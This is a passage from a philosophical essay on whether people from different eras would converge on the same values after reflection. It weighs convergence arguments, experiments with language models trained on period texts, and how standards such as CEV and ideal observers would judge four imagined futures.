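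In the one-number model, this mechanism moves each generation some fraction of the way towards the moral truth, t. If the fraction is a tenth, the rule is v → 0.9v + 0.1t, which brings every era to t. If Huemer is right, the eras would agree, and their shared values would come from a source that belongs to no era, since no theorist chose t. But a society's wealth, or pressure from a powerful neighbour, could pull values towards some other point by a rule of the same form. A steady trend is therefore evidence that something is pulling values, but it doesn't identify the cause.

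Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the convergence involved much less coincidence than Huemer supposes. The campaigns against slavery and racism were linked from the beginning, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries also imitated, negotiated with and coerced one another. They adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations in 1948, after a war that many of them had been involved in.

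Whether societies came to their values independently greatly affects how much their agreement proves. Suppose that moral truth plays no part, and that each society is as likely to drift towards liberal values as away from them. The chance that twenty societies all become liberal is about one in a million if they drift independently, but one in two if nineteen of them copy the twentieth.

Huemer could reasonably answer that scientific beliefs spread by copying too, since most people who know that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old took somebody's word for it. But a country that learns its geology from another can repeat the measurements, whereas with values it can only repeat the reflection, using habits of judgment that it may have picked up along with the values.

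Hopster also points to causes that many societies shared, such as rising wealth, new technology and trade between strangers. For slavery, he relies on Nigel Pleasants, who found that people had questioned its morality long before the abolitionists gained much support. The campaign succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. This counts against the idea that a new moral insight started the change, though a realist can say that people often see a truth before they are able to act on it.

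Cofnas disputes the third premise. He argues that foraging bands overthrew their dominant males around 200,000 years ago, and that their members, or at least the adult men, then lived as near-equals. Farming brought back steep hierarchies, and people have resisted them ever since because hardly anyone likes being beaten, robbed or ruled by terror. People also find it easier to empathize with outsiders as their societies grow safer and richer. On this view, the liberal trend is partly a return to the near-equality of foraging bands, and moral truth isn't needed to explain it.

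If Cofnas is right, Huemer's argument for realism fails, but people starting from different eras may be more likely to reach the same values. People in 1300 disliked being beaten as much as people do now, so the same pressure would operate from many different starting points. The agreement would mainly cover what people want for themselves and can demand from others. Whether it would extend to animals and others who cannot make such demands would depend on how far people's empathy extends.

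Both sides also tend to overlook a problem with the first premise. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that history shows change but not convergence, which would require opinions to vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. If two societies move from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale of compassion, both have become much more compassionate, but the gap between them is the same. The post also finds that the familiar effects of growing wealth fit the variation in values much better than slow moral learning does.

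The most serious weakness in comparing eras is that each era descends from the one before. The people of 1850 learned their values from the people of 1800, so agreement between them is not an independent second trial. History follows only one path, so people in a civilization that follows the precedent rule from 0.55 up to 1 will see steady progress and have no record showing that a start at 0.45 would have taken them to 0.

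### Rules that sixty societies share

Comparing societies that had less contact with one another avoids part of this problem. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory that morality consists of ways to solve problems of cooperation. If the theory is right, people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. The researchers searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for passages about these behaviours and recorded whether people there treated them as good or bad.

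Of the 962 such judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. The accounts did not mention all seven behaviours in every society, but a missing mention is weak evidence that people there did not consider the behaviour good.

This is impressive evidence that human values have a limited range of starting points, but it is little evidence of where they would end. Curry and his colleagues observed that societies rank the seven rules differently, and v measures that ranking. An era at 0.1 and an era at 0.9 both approve of compassion and honour, so both would pass this test. The rules also don't specify who belongs to the group that one should help. Two of them, bravery and deference to superiors, conflict somewhat with the liberal trend, which has made people less impressed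 by warriors and by rank. Someone who extrapolated from the rules could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the future than someone who extrapolated from the trend.

One would also expect this kind of overlap from Adam Smith's argument from survival. Most ethnographers worked in the last two centuries, so the study compares places much better than it compares eras.

### What present agreement is worth

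In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people with power would converge on the correct view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They are writing about people who live after superintelligent advisers arrive, but most of their reasoning applies equally to the idealized people of different eras.

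People with very different outlooks now favour health, wealth and freedom. They may agree only because these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once resources are no longer scarce. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. If they had far more power over how lives go, the first might work towards a uniform bliss with few preferences, which the second would regard as close to worthless.

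The essay also suggests that people agree partly because they have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but may be far apart after 100 miles. If reflection is even partly a random walk, more of it would move the values of different eras further apart. Michael Smith and Parfit assume that reflection also pulls people toward the same values, strongly enough to overcome this drift, but present agreement cannot show that such a pull exists.

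Moorhouse and MacAskill add that power can produce agreement that later becomes sincere. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under heavy pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that modern values might have been less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

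Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that an ethical view has to fix many details, which they call free parameters, and that reflection may not settle them. Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has yet had. If there are twenty independent questions like these and two eras have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all twenty is about 12 per cent. Moral realism would make shared beliefs more likely, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the true view to seem alien to most people, and they compare persuading them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Those people might then decline to act on the true view.

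I find the point about free parameters a convincing reason to doubt complete agreement. How much this matters depends on what the standard is for. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a very demanding target, because they think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value available. Someone who wants to tell decent futures from dreadful ones needs far less agreement. If every era ended somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, people from different eras would disagree about the best mix of compassion and honour, but they would all condemn a society at 0.01.

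A post in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a disagreement between people who think a great future must remain recognizably human in its values and people who think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps even in who lives there. Both camps want to prevent obvious catastrophes, but they might disagree profoundly about everything after that.

The second half of *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether groups with different values could trade instead of agreeing. For example, one group could shape the Milky Way to its liking while another takes the remaining galaxies. This might work well among contemporaries, but it doesn't help the people of 1300, who have nothing to offer people in the year 7000 and no way to hold them to a bargain.

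### Language models trained on a single period

Researchers can't rerun history from a different start, but they can now train a language model on the texts of one period and ask it new questions. An early effort, *ProgressGym* (2024), used texts from 1221 to 2022 to build 18 models, two for each of nine centuries. Its tasks include tracking changes in values and predicting the next ones. These tasks are closer to extending a trend than to idealizing anyone, and Yudkowsky had rejected trend-following for his own proposal. The models were also built by further training modern models on old texts, so they could retain modern assumptions.

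Such assumptions are hard to remove. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), fine-tuning a modern model on period prose produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. It is safer to train a model from scratch on text no later than a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford did this with text from before 1931 in *Introducing talkie* (2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model that stops at 1913 and assigns increasingly low probability to later events, as it should. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese, which offers a starting point outside the English-speaking world.

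In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk either to talkie or to a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants then tried to predict whether the model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that earlier generations were kinder and more honest than their own. Afterwards, participants who had talked to talkie, the 1930 model, held this belief less strongly than those who had talked to GPT-5.5. The experiment tested the effect on living people's beliefs and did not examine what values talkie would reach if asked to reflect.

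Two experiments with present-day models examine something like reflection. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six models repeatedly revised themselves. Whether and when a model stopped changing depended mainly on which model it was, and much less on the goal it had been given. This hints that the outcome depends on the starting point, although the study measured whether each model stopped changing, not whether they all reached the same final state. The models kept a shared core of values throughout, which is unsurprising because companies built them within a few years of one another from much the same material.

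*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a reason for caution about any such procedure. Rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments made its verdicts firmer and more stable, but it also made the model more likely to accept whatever framing a user supplied and lowered its score on a test of identifying the morals of fables. Stable verdicts may therefore show only that a model has become good at defending what it was told.

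A direct test could combine the two lines of work by training separate models on texts up to 1700, 1800 and 1913, and another on Classical Chinese. Researchers would give every model the same facts and arguments in many different orders, and measure how each model's answers weighed compassion against honour before and after. If two runs of the 1700 model ended as far apart as a run of the 1700 model and a run of the 1913 model, the starting era would have made no visible difference, and the main concern would be the order of the arguments. If models from different eras still differed in every order, that procedure would have failed to give the same verdict from every era's texts. The test might also show which disagreements remain once the models have the facts.

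Agreement would be harder to interpret than disagreement. A collection of English texts up to 1913 contains nearly everything in a collection up to 1800, so models trained on them would not be independent, and agreement from the Chinese model would be stronger evidence than agreement from several extra English ones. Researchers also have to train a period model to hold a conversation. *A Language Model from 1913* drew its examples from historical documents to keep modern attitudes out, but *Chronologic* (2026) concludes that historical models will have to lose some of their purity before they can talk to us. If a model then stopped valuing honour after a long exchange with modern researchers, it might have followed the better argument or just picked up the researchers' views.

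The results also would not show what the people of 1700 would have thought on reflection. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that talkie reflects the well-off and literate people who got into print, and that women and many others are largely missing. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what the population of its period believed. Someone in the 2020s would also have chosen the arguments and decided when to stop presenting them. Even if the models agreed perfectly, those choices might have determined what they agreed on, just as the constant 0.25 determines what the eras agree on under the averaging rule.

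## What each standard says about futures whose values have drifted

Nobody yet knows whether people from different eras would arrive at the same values after reflection. For some futures this may not matter, because people would reach the same verdict from almost any starting values. Four imagined futures can help identify where this is true.

In case A, the insect laws, biologists of the year 4000 have proved that insects feel intense pain. Courts punish anyone who sprays a field with insecticide about as severely as someone who poisons people, which a visitor from 2026 would think insane.

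In case B, the age limit, the founders of a space colony had too little air, so they killed everyone who reached seventy. Their descendants live on a planet with plenty of air but still kill everyone at seventy, dragging away those who resist, and consider this decent.

In case C (the expanders), groups that prized founding new settlements above everything else outgrew all others over ten thousand years. Nearly everyone now descends from those groups. The descendants are healthy, kind to one another and glad to be alive, but they would give up an old friendship or the last wild valley for a new settlement with little regret. They know how their values spread, have thought about it carefully and still approve.

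In case D, the empty economy, competition has filled the world with efficient agents that have little or no conscious experience. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how this could happen. People copy their minds onto computers. The copies can duplicate themselves almost instantly, so their population outgrows the economy, income falls to subsistence and small inefficiencies become fatal. To save money, the copies rent specialized modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for managing their own goals. Copies that keep doing this work themselves are outcompeted. The final society could be far more intricate and intelligent than today's without containing anyone who is conscious.

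Bostrom described this outcome to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing good results because it has so far. He did not predict it. In a milder version of the case, the workers stay conscious, but selection favours ceaseless drudgery over humour, music and love. These may have evolved partly as displays of fitness that are hard to fake, and a future agent could have an auditor certify its abilities more efficiently.

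### The insect laws and the age limit

Most people who would stop a man from burning a dog already hold the value behind the insect laws and lack only the biology. Yudkowsky's phrase "knew more" covers learning it, so a machine running coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) from people today would probably approve of the laws. Firth's ideal observer knows what insects feel and vividly imagines every sprayed field. Smith's spectator is less reliable here, because he may not know a fact that nobody in his time has discovered, and he may find it hard to imagine being a beetle. If all eras voted, the vote would probably favour the laws, though not unanimously, because some people of 1300 might still think that God made animals for human use even after learning the biology. If it is a moral fact that pain is bad, that fact already counted against spraying in 2026.

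Mogensen (2023) suggests in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that someone who cares mainly about the quality of future values might not mind if people's descendants became very alien, provided they did so "for the right reasons". On this view, what matters is whether people at the start could ratify each change. The insect laws pass this test easily, since someone could explain them to a person living today in an afternoon.

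It may be difficult to tell whether learning a fact changed people's values. *Predicting Future Morality*, a short post on Hanson's ideas, reports his suggestion that changing circumstances explain the moral changes of the last few centuries better than progress in moral reasoning does. Its example is the sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill. Perhaps the people of the year 4000 gave up insecticide only after factories began to make food without fields, and credited the biologists afterwards. In October 2026, Hanson asked readers to imagine giving a large group of the elite of 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options, as well as new facts. Imagining two groups, one given only the facts and the other only the wealth, would be more informative. If the wealth alone led people to adopt modern values, the facts would explain little of the change.

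The age limit is close to the Athenian custom of abandoning infants, so we can infer that Smith would excuse the founders but not their descendants. An ideal observer would take in the terror of a woman whom the guards drag from her kitchen, and would know that her death saves nobody. People alive today would want the killing stopped, and CEV requires less agreement to forbid something than to bring it about. A vote among all eras would include the colonists, who might be numerous, but many of them support the custom only because they believe the colony would fail without it, and idealization would remove that belief. To condemn the custom, a moral realist needs only the claim that killing people against their will is wrong without a very good reason.

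The colonists might keep the custom even after learning the truth about the air, because they had come to see death at seventy as a gift to the young. The verdict would then be less secure. Habit is sustaining the custom if idealized colonists who had never had it would not introduce it. If they would, the colonists resemble the expanders, whose values have survived reflection. Even then, some people struggle with the guards, which is a reason against the custom that has no counterpart among the expanders.

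### The expanders

Nobody in the third future is ignorant or ill-treated, so the usual improvements to a judge have nothing obvious to correct.

Smith's spectator would gladly share the expanders' pleasure in their health and friendships. He would also share their longing for a nine-hundredth settlement if he had grown up among them, but would probably find it excessive if he had grown up in 2026. Smith's argument that no lasting society can be wholly corrupt gives no reason to object to the expanders, because their society lasts at least as well as any other.

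Ideal observers whose minds are normal for 2026 would probably react differently to the expanders' way of life than those whose minds are normal for an expander. If Firth's theory admits both, that way of life is neither right nor wrong.

A vote among all eras would be easy for the expanders to win, since they are likely to outnumber everyone who lived before them.

CEV started today is harder to predict, because people's extrapolated wishes about expansion may not agree. Arbital recommends that the machine leave alone matters on which those wishes disagree, so it should save people from paperclip maximizers but not choose their pizza toppings. This works for pizza because people's taste in toppings doesn't affect how fast they multiply. If the machine leaves expansion alone, selection will determine the outcome. Yudkowsky also wanted CEV to look ahead for ways the past might threaten parts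 of the future that people will come to value. A machine that did this would probably let some people expand but stop them from crowding out every other way of life.

Moral facts would settle the matter, but people disagree about what they are. If Rachels is right that pleasure matters regardless of who feels it, a million happy settlements are a very good result. But if friendship and wild places also matter for their own sake, the expanders have lost something that their happiness does not replace.

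### The empty economy

Bostrom's verdict on the last case starts from present human values. He asks whether people would favour such a world "upon reflection", and thinks most would value an alien mind only if they believed it could have conscious experience. He compares the agents to corporations and states, which people readily abolish when they no longer benefit anyone. He would also call it a disaster if the number of conscious people did not fall but their share of the world's wealth kept shrinking, because the other agents would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives.

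CEV started today would almost certainly agree with Bostrom, since nearly everyone alive values some experience. Smith's spectator would have nobody to sympathize with. Smith noticed that people pity the dead for lying in a cold grave, although the dead feel nothing, and a spectator might similarly imagine feelings in a busy machine until he learned that it had none. Firth's observer, who perceives every experience, would find none in that world, and would regret the loss if its mind were otherwise like a human one. Campbell's purely benevolent observer would be indifferent to the agents and would prefer any future with happy people in it.

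In a vote of all eras, the result depends on who qualifies as a voter. If only conscious beings qualify, the agents have no votes and the future loses, but if having goals is enough, the agents could outvote every conscious being that ever lived. Mogensen notes that many philosophers think a being matters morally only if it can have good or bad experiences, while others hold that preferences without experience may suffice. Moral realists would divide in the same way. Someone who thinks that only experience matters should accept that the empty economy contains nothing good and nothing bad. It would then be worse than a happy future but better than a miserable one, including a world of conscious workers who hated their work.

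| Standard | A: insect laws | B: age limit | C: expanders | D: empty economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's spectator, brought up today | Approves once informed | Condemns | Finds their passion excessive | Finds nobody to sympathize with |
| Firth's ideal observer | Approves | Condemns | Neither right nor wrong if observers split | Regrets it if its mind is otherwise human |
| CEV started today | Approves | Forbids | Probably allows it within limits | Forbids |
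| Vote of all eras | Probably approves | Condemns | Approves if expanders vote | Rejects if only the conscious vote |
| Moral facts | Right if pain is bad | Wrong | Depends on what besides pleasure is good | Empty of value if only experience matters |

### Starting from the expanders instead

Suppose the expanders build a machine to extrapolate their own volition. Its output would favor expansion, because they still value expansion after reflection. It might rate the people of 2026 poorly for planting gardens when they could have started expanding. If a machine started today would rate the expanders' future as a great loss, the same procedure would have produced both verdicts.

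Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* gives a reason to expect large disagreements from small differences. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence argue that a powerful machine with values slightly different from ours would create a future we would find almost worthless. Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines, since people's values also differ a little and might diverge in the same way if each person reflected for a long time and then gained enormous power.

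How bad this would be depends on how the values differ. Suppose the people of each era must divide a galaxy between settlement and wilderness, and they score the result by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the two. People who give settlement a weight of 0.51 and wilderness 0.49 do best by settling everything. People with the weights reversed do best by settling nothing, but they would still score a fully settled galaxy at 0.49 out of a possible 0.51. Now suppose people value only the combination, so they multiply the two shares together. Their ideal is an even split, which scores 0.25, and a fully settled galaxy scores zero. Slightly different weights may therefore make little difference to how good the future is, but a future can lose all its value if the people who choose it leave out one thing that matters. Carlsmith's worry is most serious for people like the expanders, who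 hardly care about wilderness.

One response to the two machines is that each verdict is correct relative to the people it started from. This fits the theories of Lewis and Street, and no one has to find a mistake in the expanders' reasoning. Yudkowsky similarly thought that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own criterion. He could accept this as long as people ended up in what he called a "Nice Place to Live", but the expanders and the people of 2026 disagree about what makes a place nice. Relativists can still act on their own verdict and try to prevent the expanders' future, but they would have to admit that the expanders, if they came to exist, could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong.

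A defender of the present could instead claim special authority for the earlier starting point, on the grounds that people today have to decide and that the expanders' values replaced theirs through faster growth rather than better argument. Mogensen mentions a related view, that present values are no doubt badly mistaken but may still offer the best chance of a good future, because the alternative is to leave it to indifferent nature or the values of some successor species. But selection shaped present values as well, and if being earlier confers authority, people in 1300 had more of it than people today. This defence is a stronger case for letting people today use their own judgment than for thinking that judgment is right.

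A more modest proposal is to rely only on verdicts that both starting points share. A thought experiment by Yudkowsky supports it. Al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence worry that they might be mistaken, so they ask what they would advise an atheist in their position to do. They cannot expect him to consult only Muslims, so they advise him to consult everybody, and then follow the same advice themselves. The expanders and the people of 2026 could likewise advise each other to take both peoples' values into account, and neither would be favouring itself. But the verdicts they share would cover murder and torture, not expansion. If nobody acted without a shared verdict, the expanders would win by default, because they would keep growing. Somebody would also have to decide which starting points to include, since adding agents that care only about output would leave hardly any agreement.

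Moral realists can say that one side is mistaken about a moral fact. That matches how the disagreement would feel to both sides, and gives them a reason to keep inquiring. People today could add that selection explains why the expanders are so confident, whether or not they are right. But that argument, which is Street's, applies equally to the love people today have for their children. If exactly one side is right and nothing else distinguishes them, each should give itself a 50% chance of being right.

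In practice, these responses differ less than they seem to. A relativist and a believer in the authority of the present would both act on present values. Someone who thinks there is a moral fact but isn't sure what it is has reason to keep both possibilities open. Reserving some galaxies would do this, because people could still settle them later, and settlement is hard to reverse. The expanders would object that every century of delay prevents lives that could have been lived, which is a reasonable objection on a view that adds up happiness.

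### Survival as a tie-breaker

One way to break the tie is to side with whichever values last, a rule that seems to need nobody's values. Hanson comes close to this in his work on cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines a 2024 talk in which he holds that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. In the last few centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have become less common, so there is much less to weed out harmful changes.

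In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson argues, much as Cofnas does, that present values are largely a return to those of foragers. To test this, he asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify them. In the last century, 89 per cent of the changes the models could classify were towards forager ways. The figures for the two centuries before that were 59 and 65 per cent, and the figure for 1400 to 1726 was only 37 per cent. These results are suggestive, but the models learned from modern writing and used categories Hanson supplied. One reader also asked how anyone knows that foragers were equals.

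Hanson expects present civilization to fall and much less forager-like ones to replace it, perhaps built by descendants of the Amish and of the Haredim, strictly observant Jews who tend to have large families. Those civilizations would be a real counterpart of the expanders. In October 2026 he warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He wants societies to respect adaptiveness far more when they express their deepest values. Large societies might adopt sacred goals incompatible with collapse, and smaller ones might aim directly at their own long-term survival.

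Adaptiveness does not depend on any era's opinions, but it is a poor measure of what is good. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make their victory good. The agents of the empty economy would also be adaptive. Hanson's argument is more convincing as a constraint. People who cannot sustain a society that shares their values will have little influence on the distant future, however good those values are.

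Hanson and Bostrom agree that selection can overwhelm what people care about, but they recommend nearly opposite remedies. Bostrom would have society change which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that still enjoy their lives. He thinks this would work only under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, because otherwise less scrupulous rivals would win. Hanson thinks the wish to coordinate against dangerous competition is a forager habit that has already led to far too much regulation. Bostrom's remedy would also give the generation that set the taxes great influence over all later values. That influence is easier to defend when used to prevent an empty world, which nearly every human would dread, than when used to prevent the expanders.

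### Whether the past may veto the future

Yudkowsky asked whether people in the past should have a veto over a future they could see in advance, and compared America in 1800 with America in 2000. The abolitionists of 1800 might be glad to learn that slavery had ended. Others would be horrified that federal law had forced every state to accept what they saw as a few people's opinion that black people were persons. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. Yudkowsky concluded that something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify people today, however good that future is, because things will improve.

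The example depends partly on whom one asks. The US census of 1800 counted nearly 900,000 enslaved people among 5.3 million inhabitants, and they would be unlikely to have rejected the year 2000 because slavery had been abolished. But Yudkowsky's main point is sound, since a reaction that nearly every future would provoke is weak evidence of whether a particular future is good or bad. Suppose that good and bad futures are equally likely, and that a visitor would be shocked by 95 per cent of the good ones and 99 per cent of the bad ones. The visitor's shock then raises the probability that the future is bad from 50 to 51 per cent.

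A visitor's later change of heart may be equally poor evidence. The blog post *Don't Be An Asch-Hole* (2014) imagines someone from the slaveholding South who spends a few years in the present. He would learn few relevant facts, since everyone in his own time already knew that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass was intelligent, and it changed nobody's mind. Still, the author cannot imagine him supporting slavery for long. If he changed his mind, the main cause would be that everyone around him thought slavery was wrong. Someone who moved to the colony with the age limit might get used to the killings in the same way. It would be better to give visitors the facts and arguments and ask for their opinion before they know what the inhabitants think.

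Yudkowsky considered giving a veto to one person, the Last Judge. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded to look at the machine's predicted outcome and answer only 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. Arbital adds that a refusal should give the programmers no other information, and suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Yudkowsky allowed "off switches" but forbade "steering wheels", and the restriction is meant to keep the power to refuse an outcome from becoming a power to choose one.

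The distinction disappears if the programmers adjust the machine and try again after each refusal. A judge who found nine out of ten acceptable futures too strange would see ten of them, on average, before approving one, and the approved future would probably resemble the judge's own time. Yudkowsky expected that, as the judge, he would not answer ten such dilemmas correctly.

The four cases suggest what mistakes a judge would make. A judge who glimpsed the insect laws might see only gardeners in prison and reject that future. The same judge might approve of the empty economy, with its wealth, advanced technology and no sign of suffering, unless they thought to ask whether anyone there was conscious. The expanders would impress the judge, and only the age limit would look as bad as it is. A Last Judge would be much more useful for catching a gross failure, such as a world made of paperclips,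 because recognizing one doesn't require unusual wisdom or the values of any particular century.

### Estimating an undated verdict from a particular date

Anyone who tries to work out what a judge belonging to no generation would say has to reason from within their own time. A moral realist in 2026 may believe that the truth about the expanders is the same for everyone, but her estimate of it relies on judgments she learned in her own time. The best she can do is imagine starting from different judgments and see which of her conclusions stay the same.

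One easily overlooked weakness of this exercise is that the person doing it chooses which starting points to try. A scholar in 1300 who imagined only various kinds of Christian might have concluded that no reasonable people could deny that heresy is evil. People today have records of many more societies, but none from the future. A verdict that requires little of its starting values is more likely to hold for people nobody has thought of, so it helps to ask how much each verdict requires.

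Condemning the age limit requires only that people mind being killed and that their minding counts for something when nobody gains from their deaths. Approving the insect laws requires some existing concern about animal pain and knowledge of the relevant biology. Many people in many centuries have had that concern, but not all, so this verdict is slightly less secure.

People must value some kind of experience to reject the empty economy. Nearly everyone who has enjoyed a meal or loved a child could meet that requirement, including the expanders, who are glad to be alive and would not want unfeeling machines to replace them. The verdict fails only if one starts from the values of the agents in that economy, or from those of someone who prizes complexity or output whether or not anybody experiences it. The verdict therefore depends on having a conscious life rather than on the century in which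 one lives.

Judging the expanders requires far more, because the verdict depends on how highly someone ranks new settlements against friendship, wilderness and everything else people have loved. Slightly different rankings could lead to opposite conclusions, as in the example of the divided galaxy. People in 2026 can try to work out what they would think on reflection and act on it, but they have little reason to expect that people starting from most other eras would agree.
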